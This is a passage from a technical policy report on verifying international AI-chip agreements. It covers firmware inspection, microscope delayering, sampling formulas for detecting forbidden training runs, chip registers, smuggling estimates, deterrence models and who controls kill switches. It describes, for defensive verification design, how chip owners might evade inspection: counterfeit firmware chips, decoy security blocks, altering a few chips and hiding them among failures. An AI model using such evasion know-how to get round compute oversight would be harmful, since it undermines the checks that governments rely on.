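The owner could have fitted a counterfeit storage chip that gives the inspector's reading device one version of the firmware and the processor another. X-rays might reveal the counterfeit, but it is simpler for the inspector to install a new storage chip that already contains the agreed firmware. Reading the old chip still provides evidence of what the machine was running, but it shows only the current contents. To detect earlier changes, Baker and colleagues suggest building an increase-only counter into the processor that advances whenever the processor runs without properly signed firmware.

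The inspector also needs reference measurements that both sides accept. If the verifier doesn't trust the designer's published hashes, Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides emulate a correct start-up together, on a system that keeps the owner's code private, and record the measurements. If the inspected machine's measurements match these, it has the agreed firmware. That firmware could still contain backdoors, so someone has to review its source code.

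The first boot stage is harder to reach because it is usually in read-only memory inside the processor. The inspector could use the processor to read out a copy, but would then depend on circuits that might be compromised. Baker and colleagues suggest delayering the chip and scanning the memory, ideally only the part that holds this first stage. In many read-only memories, each bit is the presence or absence of a tiny connection or transistor, so a laboratory can read the bits from the image and compare them with the agreed code. Some designs store the bits in the dopants instead, which requires the more difficult imaging. Flash memory stores them as electric charge, which an ordinary image does not show.

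Every chip of the same model should have the same first boot stage, so the laboratory can reuse the reference for each chip it opens. But if the inspectors find a flaw in that stage, the manufacturer often cannot correct it in existing chips, as happened with Apple's boot memory. The verifier might then have to stop accepting attestations from every chip of that model.

### Scanning less, or scanning in parallel

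Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. An Nvidia H100 has an area of about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of it, and longer if its smaller features required sharper images.

One solution Baker and colleagues propose is to scan only the parts that matter most, such as the security block that stores the keys and checks the firmware. If the block covers one square millimetre, scanning a layer takes a day and a half instead of years. The verifier may also need less of the design, so the manufacturer could keep the layout of the computing cores secret.

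The block could be a decoy. Even if it is flawless, the rest of the chip might ignore it or have another way to start unsigned firmware. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier must confirm that the block controls the rest of the chip. The inspector therefore has to trace the wires from the block to the circuits they control, which takes more time and requires more disclosure.

Baker and colleagues would also divide the layers among several sampled chips. Suppose a chip has $N$ layers, and each takes time $r$ to remove and $t$ to photograph. One chip and one microscope need about $N(r+t)$. With $N$ chips and $N$ microscopes, the laboratory can grind each chip down to a different layer and photograph them all at once, so the time falls to about

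$$Nr + t$$

At 36 hours per layer, photography alone would take 22 days for a block with 15 layers. A laboratory could cut this to 36 hours by photographing each layer on a different chip at the same time, but it would destroy 15 chips, worth nearly half a million dollars if they were H100s. It could save more time by using microscopes with several electron beams or by cutting each chip into slices.

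Dividing the layers among several chips works only if the chips are identical. A laboratory can use this method to look for a backdoor that the factory put into every chip, because it can combine images of different layers from different chips into one design. But an owner may have altered a single layer in some of the chips, and the laboratory will miss the change if it photographs a different layer of an altered chip. To look for tampering by the owner, it therefore has to examine all the relevant layers of each chip it selects.

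## How many chips must be inspected

A verifier cannot take apart every chip a company owns, and even a two-hour check of each one would occupy a large staff, so the verifier has to inspect a sample. How large the sample must be depends mainly on how many chips the owner has to alter to cheat.

### The sampling rule

Suppose the owner has altered a fraction $q$ of the chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip finds the tampering with probability $d$. The chance that $s$ randomly chosen inspections find at least one case is about

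$$P = 1 - (1 - qd)^s$$

For a 95% chance, $s$ has to be roughly $3/(qd)$. An owner with 100,000 chips gives these results:

| Altered chips | Chance of noticing the tampering on an altered chip | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 598 |
| 10 | 0.9 | About 28,800 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Impossible |

The formula allows an inspector to draw the same chip twice, which makes little difference in a sample of a few hundred. For ten altered chips, it gives about 33,300 inspections, but an inspector who never repeats a chip needs only about 28,800. If the owner has altered only one chip, inspecting all 100,000 still gives only a 90% chance of detecting the tampering, because the inspector may miss it when examining that chip.

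Sampling therefore works well against cheating that needs many altered chips but badly against cheating that needs only one, such as stealing an attestation key that many machines can then use. A large stock also helps the owner hide altered chips. If the 1,000 altered chips were among a million instead of 100,000, the verifier would need about 3,330 inspections instead of 332.

The rule assumes that each inspection is a separate chance to catch the owner. That is reasonable if inspectors miss things because they are tired, or because the owner restored some seals better than others. But if the owner has an attack that the inspectors' method cannot detect, $d$ is zero for every chip, and 10,000 inspections are no better than ten. If there is a 20% chance that the owner has such an attack, no sample can raise the overall chance of detection above 80%. The verifier would then gain more from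 a second method of inspection than from a larger sample.

Chips in the same server are not independent samples, because an owner who opens a server will probably alter all eight accelerators in it. It is therefore better to check one chip in each of 332 servers than all eight chips in each of 42 servers, although this takes more travel. If 1% of servers contain altered chips, a sample of 42 servers has only a 34% chance of including at least one such server.

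Inspectors also have to select chips at random and give short notice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of a US bill against chip smuggling that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits among the acceptable safeguards but does not require random ones. In mid-November negotiators were still considering the bill as part of the annual defence act. Two rival governments would also have to trust that the selection was random. They could choose serial numbers with the method that Cankaya and colleagues use in their gateway, where each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's.

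### Shavit's formula

A verifier doesn't know how many chips a cheating owner will alter, but it does know how large a training run the rules forbid. Shavit uses this to calculate $s$, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-qd)}$$

Here $q$ and $d$ play the same roles as in the simple rule, but the verifier calculates them from the size of the run and the logging rate:

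$$q = \frac{H}{aTC} \qquad d = 1 - e^{-fT_m}$$

- $p$ is the chance of detection that the verifier wants.
- $H$ is the size of the training run, in arithmetic operations.
- $a$ is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day.
- $T$ is the length of the run in days.
- $C$ is the number of chips the owner has.
- $f$ is the average number of times a day that a chip logs a snapshot of the model's weights.
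- $T_m$ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The owner needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips to finish the run in time. Dividing by $C$ gives these chips' share of the stock, $q$. The variable $d$ is the chance that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. It is 95% if chips log one every ten days on average and a period lasts 30 days. The factor $T_m/T$ spreads the inspections over the whole run, since a year-long run gives the verifier about 12 rounds.

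Shavit's results from 2023, for a 90% chance of detection and chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, were:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
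| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Too few chips | Too few chips | 58 |

The caption gives $T$ as 30 days, but the numbers match a run lasting a year with 30-day monitoring periods. The difference is negligible for the larger stocks. A longer run needs fewer chips, so each inspection is less likely to select one of them, but the verifier also makes more inspections before the run ends. Shavit calculates that an owner who makes a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the owner either, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

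The guarantee applies only to runs of at least $2H$. A snapshot from the first $H$ operations does not prove that the run exceeded $H$, since the owner could have stopped there, and a run that barely exceeds $H$ leaves few later snapshots. Shavit suggests halving $H$ to compensate, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

### The calculation for 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from Epoch AI. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives total sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by comparing a chip's peak speed with an H100's. *AI Chip Sales*, also from Epoch AI, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

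The formula gives the same answer for 20.2 million H100s as for 8.8 million TPUv7s, because $a$ and $C$ appear in it only as a product, which is the stock's total capacity. In a mixed stock, an owner could use only the fastest chips, so the verifier should make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

Suppose the rules set a threshold of $10^{27}$ operations. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day, so a year-long run at the threshold needs

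$$\frac{10^{27}}{8.64 \times 10^{19} \times 365} \approx 31{,}700$$

H100s, or one in 637 of the world's stock. With a snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection, the verifier has to inspect about 1,540 chips a year. Lower thresholds need far more:

| Threshold in operations | H100s needed for a year-long run | Inspections a year, worldwide | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
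| 10²⁵ | 317 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,170 | 15,400 | 16 |
| 10²⁷ | 31,700 | 1,540 | 2 |

A single company could easily reach a threshold of $10^{27}$ operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At full speed, they could perform $10^{27}$ operations in a week, and a tenth of them could do it in about ten weeks. These figures are for OpenAI's total capacity, not the size of any actual run, since it also needs its chips for research and for serving users.

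The figure of 1,540 inspections assumes that the owner's chips run at peak speed throughout training and use 16-bit numbers. If the chips reached only 40% of their peak speed, the run would need more of them, and about 620 inspections would be enough. Training with 8-bit numbers would usually double each chip's speed, so the owner would need about half as many chips and the verifier would need about 3,090 inspections.

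Shavit's formula also has no term for tampering that the inspector misses. The owner may have disabled the log on every chip in the run, so the verifier has to rely on finding physical marks. If the inspector finds them on half of the altered chips, $d$ is 0.5 instead of 0.95, and the number of inspections needed rises to about 2,930.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates of the stock could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and they do not subtract retired chips. The stock is also growing quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Each time the world's stock doubles, enforcing a fixed threshold takes twice as many inspections. Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples, because they grow along with the stock.

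ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* gives an estimate of the same order of magnitude for export controls. It suggests that 5,000 random inspections a year could give US officials more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. By the simple rule, 5,000 perfect inspections would have a 90% chance of detecting at least one missing chip if about one in 2,200 were missing, or 2,300 out of five million.

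### False alarms

If inspectors wrongly suspect tampering on 1% of untouched chips, inspecting 1,000 of an honest owner's chips produces about ten false alarms. Even the 332 inspections in the first example have a 96% chance of producing at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, inspectors would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 6,500 untouched chips.

When an owner does cheat, real findings can be hard to distinguish from false ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered and $d$ is 0.9, inspecting a sample of 1,000 produces about nine real findings and ten false ones. If only ten chips are altered, the 28,800 inspections produce between two and three real findings and about 288 false ones. With a threshold of $10^{27}$, the verifier would have about 15 false alarms a year worldwide, which investigators could follow up one by one. With a threshold of $10^{25}$, it would have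 about 1,500.

A second examination can remove most false alarms if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If a repair technician scratched a screw, a second inspector will see the same scratch, so the second examination would need another method, such as an X-ray or a comparison with repair records. The verifier also has to decide how to handle cases that remain ambiguous.

### Chips that break or disappear

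An owner whose altered chip is selected for inspection could claim that it recently broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an honest owner with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. A dishonest owner who reported the same number of failures could easily hide ten altered chips among them, but not 1,000.

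The sample provides a stricter test. With 1,000 altered chips among 100,000, a sample of 332 contains about three of them. If the owner claims that all three broke in the past month, the verifier can compare this with the normal failure rate. If chips fail independently, an honest owner would have three or more failures in the past month in only about one of every 3,400 random samples of this size.

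A verifier also has to account for chips that break. If the whole stock of 20.2 million failed at the same rate, owners would discard about 91,000 chips a year, nearly three times the number needed for a year-long run at the $10^{27}$ threshold. A verifier that took owners' word that these chips were broken could lose track of enough working chips to train a forbidden model. It could require owners to hand in broken chips, and keep each chip on the sampling list until its owner does so. If many chips are missing or damaged beyond recognition, Shavit would have the verifier investigate.

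### Cheating shared among owners

A government could order several companies to contribute chips to one forbidden run. Suppose the verifier audits each company separately. A company with a million H100s would need 3.2% of them for a year-long run at the threshold, so 76 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting the run. But if 20 such companies each contributed a twentieth of the chips, 76 inspections at one company would give only an 11% chance. For the same 90% chance, the verifier would need 76 inspections at each of the 20 companies, or about 1,520 in total.

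Shavit therefore proposes treating all owners as one large owner and sampling from the world's stock, as in the calculation that gave 1,540. Concentrated ownership makes this easier to organise. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But inspecting only those five would leave plenty of room for cheating, because the other 29% amounts to almost six million H100-equivalents, and a run at the threshold would need only about one in 185 of them.

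### The need for a register

A verifier can randomly sample only the chips it knows about. All the calculations above therefore need a register of every chip and its owner, and no complete register exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without identifying the companies, and 3.4 million to small and unknown owners. It had linked 15% of the total to particular buildings, in a search that covered only large facilities.

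Smuggled chips alone could be enough for a forbidden run. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* adds up allegations of almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and warns that the true number could be higher or lower. At full speed, 300,000 H100s could perform $10^{27}$ operations in 39 days. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions a higher estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If an owner trains on smuggled chips, sampling has no chance of detecting the run, however many registered chips the verifier inspects.

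Nuclear inspectors made this mistake under an earlier IAEA system, which, according to Baker, concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

Shavit proposes starting the register at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nm or less, so a group of governments could monitor their output. The chips would then pass through a chain of custody, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. The register would link each chip's serial number to its final owner.

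Governments could build parts of such a directory from existing rules. CNAS (2025) recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, require companies to notify it when they export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips. BIS already has shipment records, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Only data centres in one special licensing programme have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

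This would cover new chips much better than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and found that seven included a chip register, but that finding hidden chips received less attention. They think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. An owner could divide the 31,700 chips among four of these smaller sites. A verifier would have to find these chips when an agreement begins.

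The register also has to stay accurate, and an auditor can check many chips in one site visit. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price. For 20.2 million chips, that means about 17,000 visits and $50 million a year. An auditor who counts the servers and looks closely at a few can confirm that the chips are present, but not that they are unaltered.

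Remote checks may be cheaper still. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that in their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The timing method relies on a secret key in each chip, which an owner may have copied, so inspectors would still have to look for tampering.

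### Inspectors and microscopes

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, a threshold of $10^{27}$ would require two inspectors and a threshold of $10^{25}$ would require 154. In 2023 Shavit estimated that a threshold near $10^{25}$ would require about 232 inspectors, assuming a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

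Two is too low for a real inspectorate, which would need teams in several regions, investigators for false alarms and people to maintain the register. Witnessing repairs could take much more work than sampling. Based on an estimate from Meta's Llama 3 run, sealed servers would be opened about 4,000 times a year for every 100,000 chips. That is about 800,000 openings a year for the whole stock, and the verifier would have to employ thousands of people to witness them all.

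Deep inspection of 1,540 chips would occupy 95 microscopes day and night for a year, because photographing 15 layers of a one-square-millimetre security block takes about 540 hours at the speed of Puschner and colleagues' microscope. The inspection would also destroy the chips, at a cost of about $48 million if they were H100s at 2025 prices, but that loss is small compared with the roughly 91,000 chips that would fail anyway.

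The choice between shallow and deep inspection depends on what each finds for its cost. If one inspection costs $c$, a 95% chance of detection costs about

$$\frac{3c}{qd}$$

so the verifier should prefer the method with the lowest $c/d$. A 540-hour examination takes 270 times as long as a two-hour check. If an hour of each costs the same, the long one is worthwhile only for attacks that the short one finds less than once in 270 tries. Many attacks inside the chip may belong in this group, because an inspector who looks only at seals and packages has almost no chance of seeing a repaired hole or a single cut wire.

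The verifier could therefore check all 1,540 chips quickly and take apart one in 20. This would need five microscopes and destroy 77 chips a year. If the owner had altered one chip in 637 in a way that only the microscope could reveal, and the laboratory noticed 90% of such changes, the verifier would have about a 10% chance of catching the owner in a given year.

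## When finding out later is too late

A verifier who takes apart 77 chips a year may have only a 10% chance of catching an owner whose alterations are visible only under a microscope. Whether that deters the owner depends on how much the owner expects to gain by cheating and would lose if caught.

### When cheating does not pay

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) defines covert adversaries for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust one another compute something together. The definition is modelled on business, politics and diplomacy, where people may cheat if they can get away with it but cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught. The paper's protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, but they do not prevent cheating. The designer can choose this probability, called the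 deterrence factor, and a lower factor requires less computation. In one protocol, a factor of about 90% takes ten scrambled copies of the computation, while 50% takes three.

Cankaya applies the model to AI agreements and sums it up in one condition. Cheating is deterred if

$$PL > G$$

where $P$ is the chance of detection, $L$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the expected gain.

This assumes that an owner who is caught keeps the gain. Aumann and Lindell point out that a bank robber who may keep the stolen money has less reason to fear arrest. If the verifier catches the owner early enough to take the gain away, the owner receives $G$ only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

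$$PL > (1-P)G$$

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a company. To deter it, the chance of detection has to exceed these values:

| Penalty | If the company keeps the gain | If it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Impossible | 67% |
| $1 billion | Impossible | 50% |
| $2 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 9% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1% |

With a penalty slightly above $10 billion, a 10% chance of detection is enough. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered and inspectors notice 90% of the alterations they examine, they would need to inspect 12 chips for a 10% chance of detection and 332 for a 95% chance. The large difference that early detection makes when the penalty is small almost disappears when the penalty is huge.

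All three quantities are the owner's estimates. A state that has practised an attack on a replica may believe that $P$ is close to zero, and a company with powerful friends may doubt that anyone will enforce the penalty. *Calling Out Cheaters* addresses doubt about the penalty for cryptographic protocols. It extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate that convinces outsiders, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. Even a low chance of detection should then be enough to deter cheating, because cheaters fear public humiliation or legal consequences. Physical inspections have no such certificate, and the nearest equivalent is an examination that both sides watch from start to finish.

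### Owners who accept the penalty

Better detection will not stop a state that breaks an agreement openly, because the state has already accepted the consequences. Other governments would learn nothing new from a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries when the purpose is only to verify a treaty, because a state that cheats openly leaves nothing to verify. They expect that if the chips must also enforce the treaty, a state might assign thousands of experts to finding flaws and then disable the protection on one accelerator after another.

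A state may also cheat secretly while being willing to pay the price if caught. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this as a choice between two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an unrestricted AI race is worth $W$. The race ends in catastrophe with probability $c$. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability $w$. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating if

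$$W(1-c)w < 1$$

The penalty for cheating is a race, because the other state abandons the restrictions as soon as it detects the breach. $w$ stays near 0.5 if the other state notices immediately, but is higher if it notices late, because the cheater has built up a lead.

For $W = 1.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the agreement is stable as long as $w$ is below 0.74. For $W = 2$, the limit falls to 0.56. If $c$ is greater than $1 - 1/W$, or one third for $W = 1.5$, no lead is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. (Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as $1/W$, which is correct only when $W = 2$.)

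The figures are illustrative. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% risk of catastrophe partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, but the decision would depend on what political leaders believe. They acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes cheating more attractive than the model suggests. If losing the race is worth half as much as the agreement, the first limit drops from 0.74 to 0.61. A verifier would then have to detect the breach sooner to keep the cheater's lead small enough.

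### Secrets that nobody can recall

Late detection is least useful when the attacker wants to copy information. Petrie and Aarne note that getting around a licence may require altering thousands or millions of chips, whereas one compromised device could be enough to steal a model's weights. An inspector who finds the opened package a month later can tell the developer about the theft, but cannot get the weights back, and nobody can prove that the thief has deleted every copy.

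Replacing a leaked key protects future messages, but a stolen model works as well as before even if the developer trains another. A penalty on the chip's owner also would not deter a thief who is an outsider or a rogue employee. Tamper-evidence still helps the developer take the compromised chip out of service and look for the culprit. But to protect the weights, the hardware has to keep the attacker out or erase the weights before the attacker can copy them.

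### Past use and future use

Petrie and Aarne choose an enclosure based on whether the owner is making a claim about the past or a promise about the future. Suppose an owner states in June that its chips have not trained a model above the agreed size since January. If the enclosures are intact and the logs are complete and trustworthy, the verifier has good reason to believe the claim. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough here, because the verifier only has to decide whether to trust a record.

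If the owner also promises not to train such a model before next January, intact enclosures in June do not show what the owner will do in July. The owner could open them and disconnect the processor that checks the rules. A tamper-evident enclosure would record the breach, but the chips would keep working. A tamper-response mechanism would disable the accelerator when the enclosure was opened, so the owner could not use those chips to break its promise.

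Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement that correspond to these two kinds of statement. Under a verification-based agreement, states use the chips to prove that they have followed the rules, and other states retaliate if they don't. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work and accept new rules only if enough of the participating states have signed them. A state cannot leave a ruleset-based agreement at once, because it would have to defeat the protection or manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give the others some time to react. But if a verification-based agreement collapses, every participant immediately has a large stock of unrestricted chips, and the race that follows could be extremely fast.

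Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, as long as it addresses the risks that led to it. If one state breaks a verification-based agreement and the other notices quickly, the other can respond in kind, so the cheater gains little by moving first. If a state secretly finds a way around enforced rules, its rival's chips are still restricted. A flaw in the software might free a whole fleet of chips at once, and the cheater could refuse to sign any change that would release its rivals.

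Aarne and Petrie's conclusion depends on fast detection. They describe an exception, where even a short breach is enough to cause catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage. With checks in nearly real time, such a breach would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025. Monthly inspections would allow much more time. A tamper-response is therefore most valuable where inspections are rare, but it can constrain both sides equally only if neither knows how to defeat it.

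### How long inspectors have

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and they plan their work around the time a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates for making finished metal components:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Metallic plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 | 7 to 10 days |
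| Unirradiated compounds or mixtures of these materials | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested its methods. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors may take longer in a state where the IAEA has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

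Under the IAEA's current goal for inspecting a facility, inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody diverted a "significant quantity" over an accounting period (the quantity component) and that nobody abruptly diverted that much during the calendar year (the timeliness component). A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. When planning for a particular state, the agency also sets performance targets, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

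For AI chips, the significant quantity could be the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run, and the conversion time could be the length of the run. By analogy with the nuclear estimates, a cautious verifier would assume the owner already has the data and has tested the software.

Petrie and Aarne give two examples that suggest a conversion time of about two months or more. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for at least 54 days. One visit a year on a random date would have a 15% chance of falling within a 56-day run. With monthly visits, at least one would always fall within the run, but the inspectors would still have to choose an altered chip and notice the alteration.

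An owner can shorten the run by using more chips. At full speed, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform $10^{27}$ operations in a week. Under Shavit's sampling scheme, shortening a run barely changes the chance of detection but greatly affects when detection happens. If monthly sampling rounds give the verifier a 90% chance of catching the owner over a year-long run, the chance of doing so by the halfway point is 68%. If the owner finishes in a month, the whole 90% chance may come from a single round after the model is complete.

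Governments also need time to respond. To stop a run, they need

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{investigate}} + T_{\text{decide}} < T_{\text{convert}}$$

Suppose a 56-day run begins just after a monthly inspection. The next inspectors arrive 30 days later and send a suspicious chip to a laboratory, which takes 22 days to photograph its security block with one microscope. Governments then have four days to decide what to do before the run ends. Baker and colleagues expect the cost of checks to rise roughly in proportion to their frequency. They also doubt that saving a few hours is worth it if requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

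There is no agreed conversion time for AI, partly because there is no agreement on what the verifier has to prevent. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Cankaya also wants to detect the use of approved models for forbidden purposes. Those models already exist, so the harm could begin as soon as somebody runs one. Cankaya wants any cheating to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, but the draft leaves open how much would matter, including whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs and how to count inference and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

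Aarne and Petrie expect better algorithms to achieve more with the same chips, which could also shorten the conversion time. The verifier would have to revise its inspection intervals regularly, and an owner who kept an improvement secret could finish the conversion sooner than the verifier expected.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been too slow. According to Baker, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. The earlier system missed secret facilities, but others discovered the programmes they belonged to, or the states abandoned them, before they had produced a weapon. A nuclear weapons programme takes years, which left time to correct such failures, but a training run that lasts weeks would leave much less.

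### An accident or an excuse

An inspector finds a broken seal on a server, and the owner says a technician tore it while replacing a fan. Accepting every such excuse would weaken deterrence, but escalating on ambiguous technical evidence is also dangerous. Cankaya cites the example of the mistaken belief, before the 2003 war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

False accusations weaken deterrence too. If an honest owner has a chance $f$ of receiving the full penalty by mistake, then honesty has an expected cost of $fL$, and the condition becomes

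$$(P-f)L > G$$

With $P$ at 10% and $f$ at 5%, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain instead of 10. If $f$ equals $P$, no penalty deters cheating, because the owner is equally likely to be punished whether or not they cheat.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the last:

1. **Request clarification.** Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts from both sides to settle misunderstandings. In the example, they could ask for the repair record and the broken fan.
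2. **Investigate the suspicious site.** The verifier could inspect more chips there and interview more staff. Nuclear inspectors sometimes measure a facility's entire stock again. Because this is slow and expensive, it gives the owner a reason to avoid accidents.
3. **Demand more information.** The tests could reveal more than whether the owner complied, and more people could examine its records. In the end, the verifier's own staff might read the owner's code.
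4. **Pause the work.** In extreme cases, the owner would have to switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. **Impose a partial penalty.** The verifier could impose part of the penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that the owner could not build up a serious violation from many small incidents, each with an excuse.

The earlier steps do less damage to an honest owner but give a dishonest owner more time. Only the pause stops a suspected run while the two sides argue. At $2 an hour for each H100, a rate that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 100,000 H100s costs $4.8 million a day. Two weeks would cost about $67 million, or 2% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. That is a high price for responding to a torn sticker, but probably a reasonable one if several chips in one cluster have been altered. A pause also works only on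 clusters the verifier knows about.

Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms it normally produces and why. They would also agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. This may be possible for a mismatch in digital records, which investigators can often reproduce. A torn seal is harder to classify, because a careless technician and a spy can leave the same tear. In such cases, a partial penalty has the advantage that it can be applied without establishing the motive.

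The agreement could also make it a violation to open a sealed server without a witness, whatever the reason. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement can define an owner's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in itself. The penalty for an unwitnessed opening would have to be modest, because honest technicians will sometimes break the rule.

### Who can switch off the chips

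A chip that disables itself can do so before any investigation, but anyone who can trigger the mechanism has power over the chip's owner. An enclosure that reacts only to its own sensors doesn't need a remote switch, so it gives other governments no direct control if it works as designed. A chip that needs a renewed licence to keep working gives direct control to whoever issues the licences.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor even in the local mechanism, to disable another state's accelerators on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce subtle errors that slow the other state's work, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear programme.

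Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want the enclosures it builds to be hard to break. This makes sense if the enclosure only shows tampering. If it can also destroy the chip, each side would have to install its rival's destructive device in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie would reduce the danger of backdoors by denying the builder the access needed to exploit them, but the chip's owner would still have to rule out a timer or hidden radio receiver that could trigger the device.

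They propose dividing the power over enforced rules among several states. All the approving states would have to sign any new rule, and rules would expire after, say, three months, so that every chip stayed up to date. A majority could extend the existing rules, so a single state could not halt the system by withholding its signature. This works with five approvers, but with two, a majority requires both, so either the United States or China could let the rules expire in a bilateral agreement. Its own chips would be affected too, but a state that was behind in AI might accept that.

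As a fallback, Aarne and Petrie would let chips in small clusters run any program, and would guarantee that chips could always run certain models the parties had approved as safe. They think this would be very difficult to implement in early versions.

Licences could be valid if any one of several major states signed them, so all of those states would have to agree before anybody could disable an owner's chips. This would protect a small country or a company from a single hostile government. However, a major state that broke the agreement could keep licensing its own chips, so the mechanism would not restrain the states that other parties are likely to worry about most.

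Some states may want the power to disable a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto that would let each bloc shut down much of the other's AI computing. They do not expect that either side would use it regularly. Its purpose would be to give the weaker side leverage to make the stronger one slow down or share its technology. A bloc could use the same leverage in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, and a government that anticipated this would have a strong reason to look secretly for a way around the veto.

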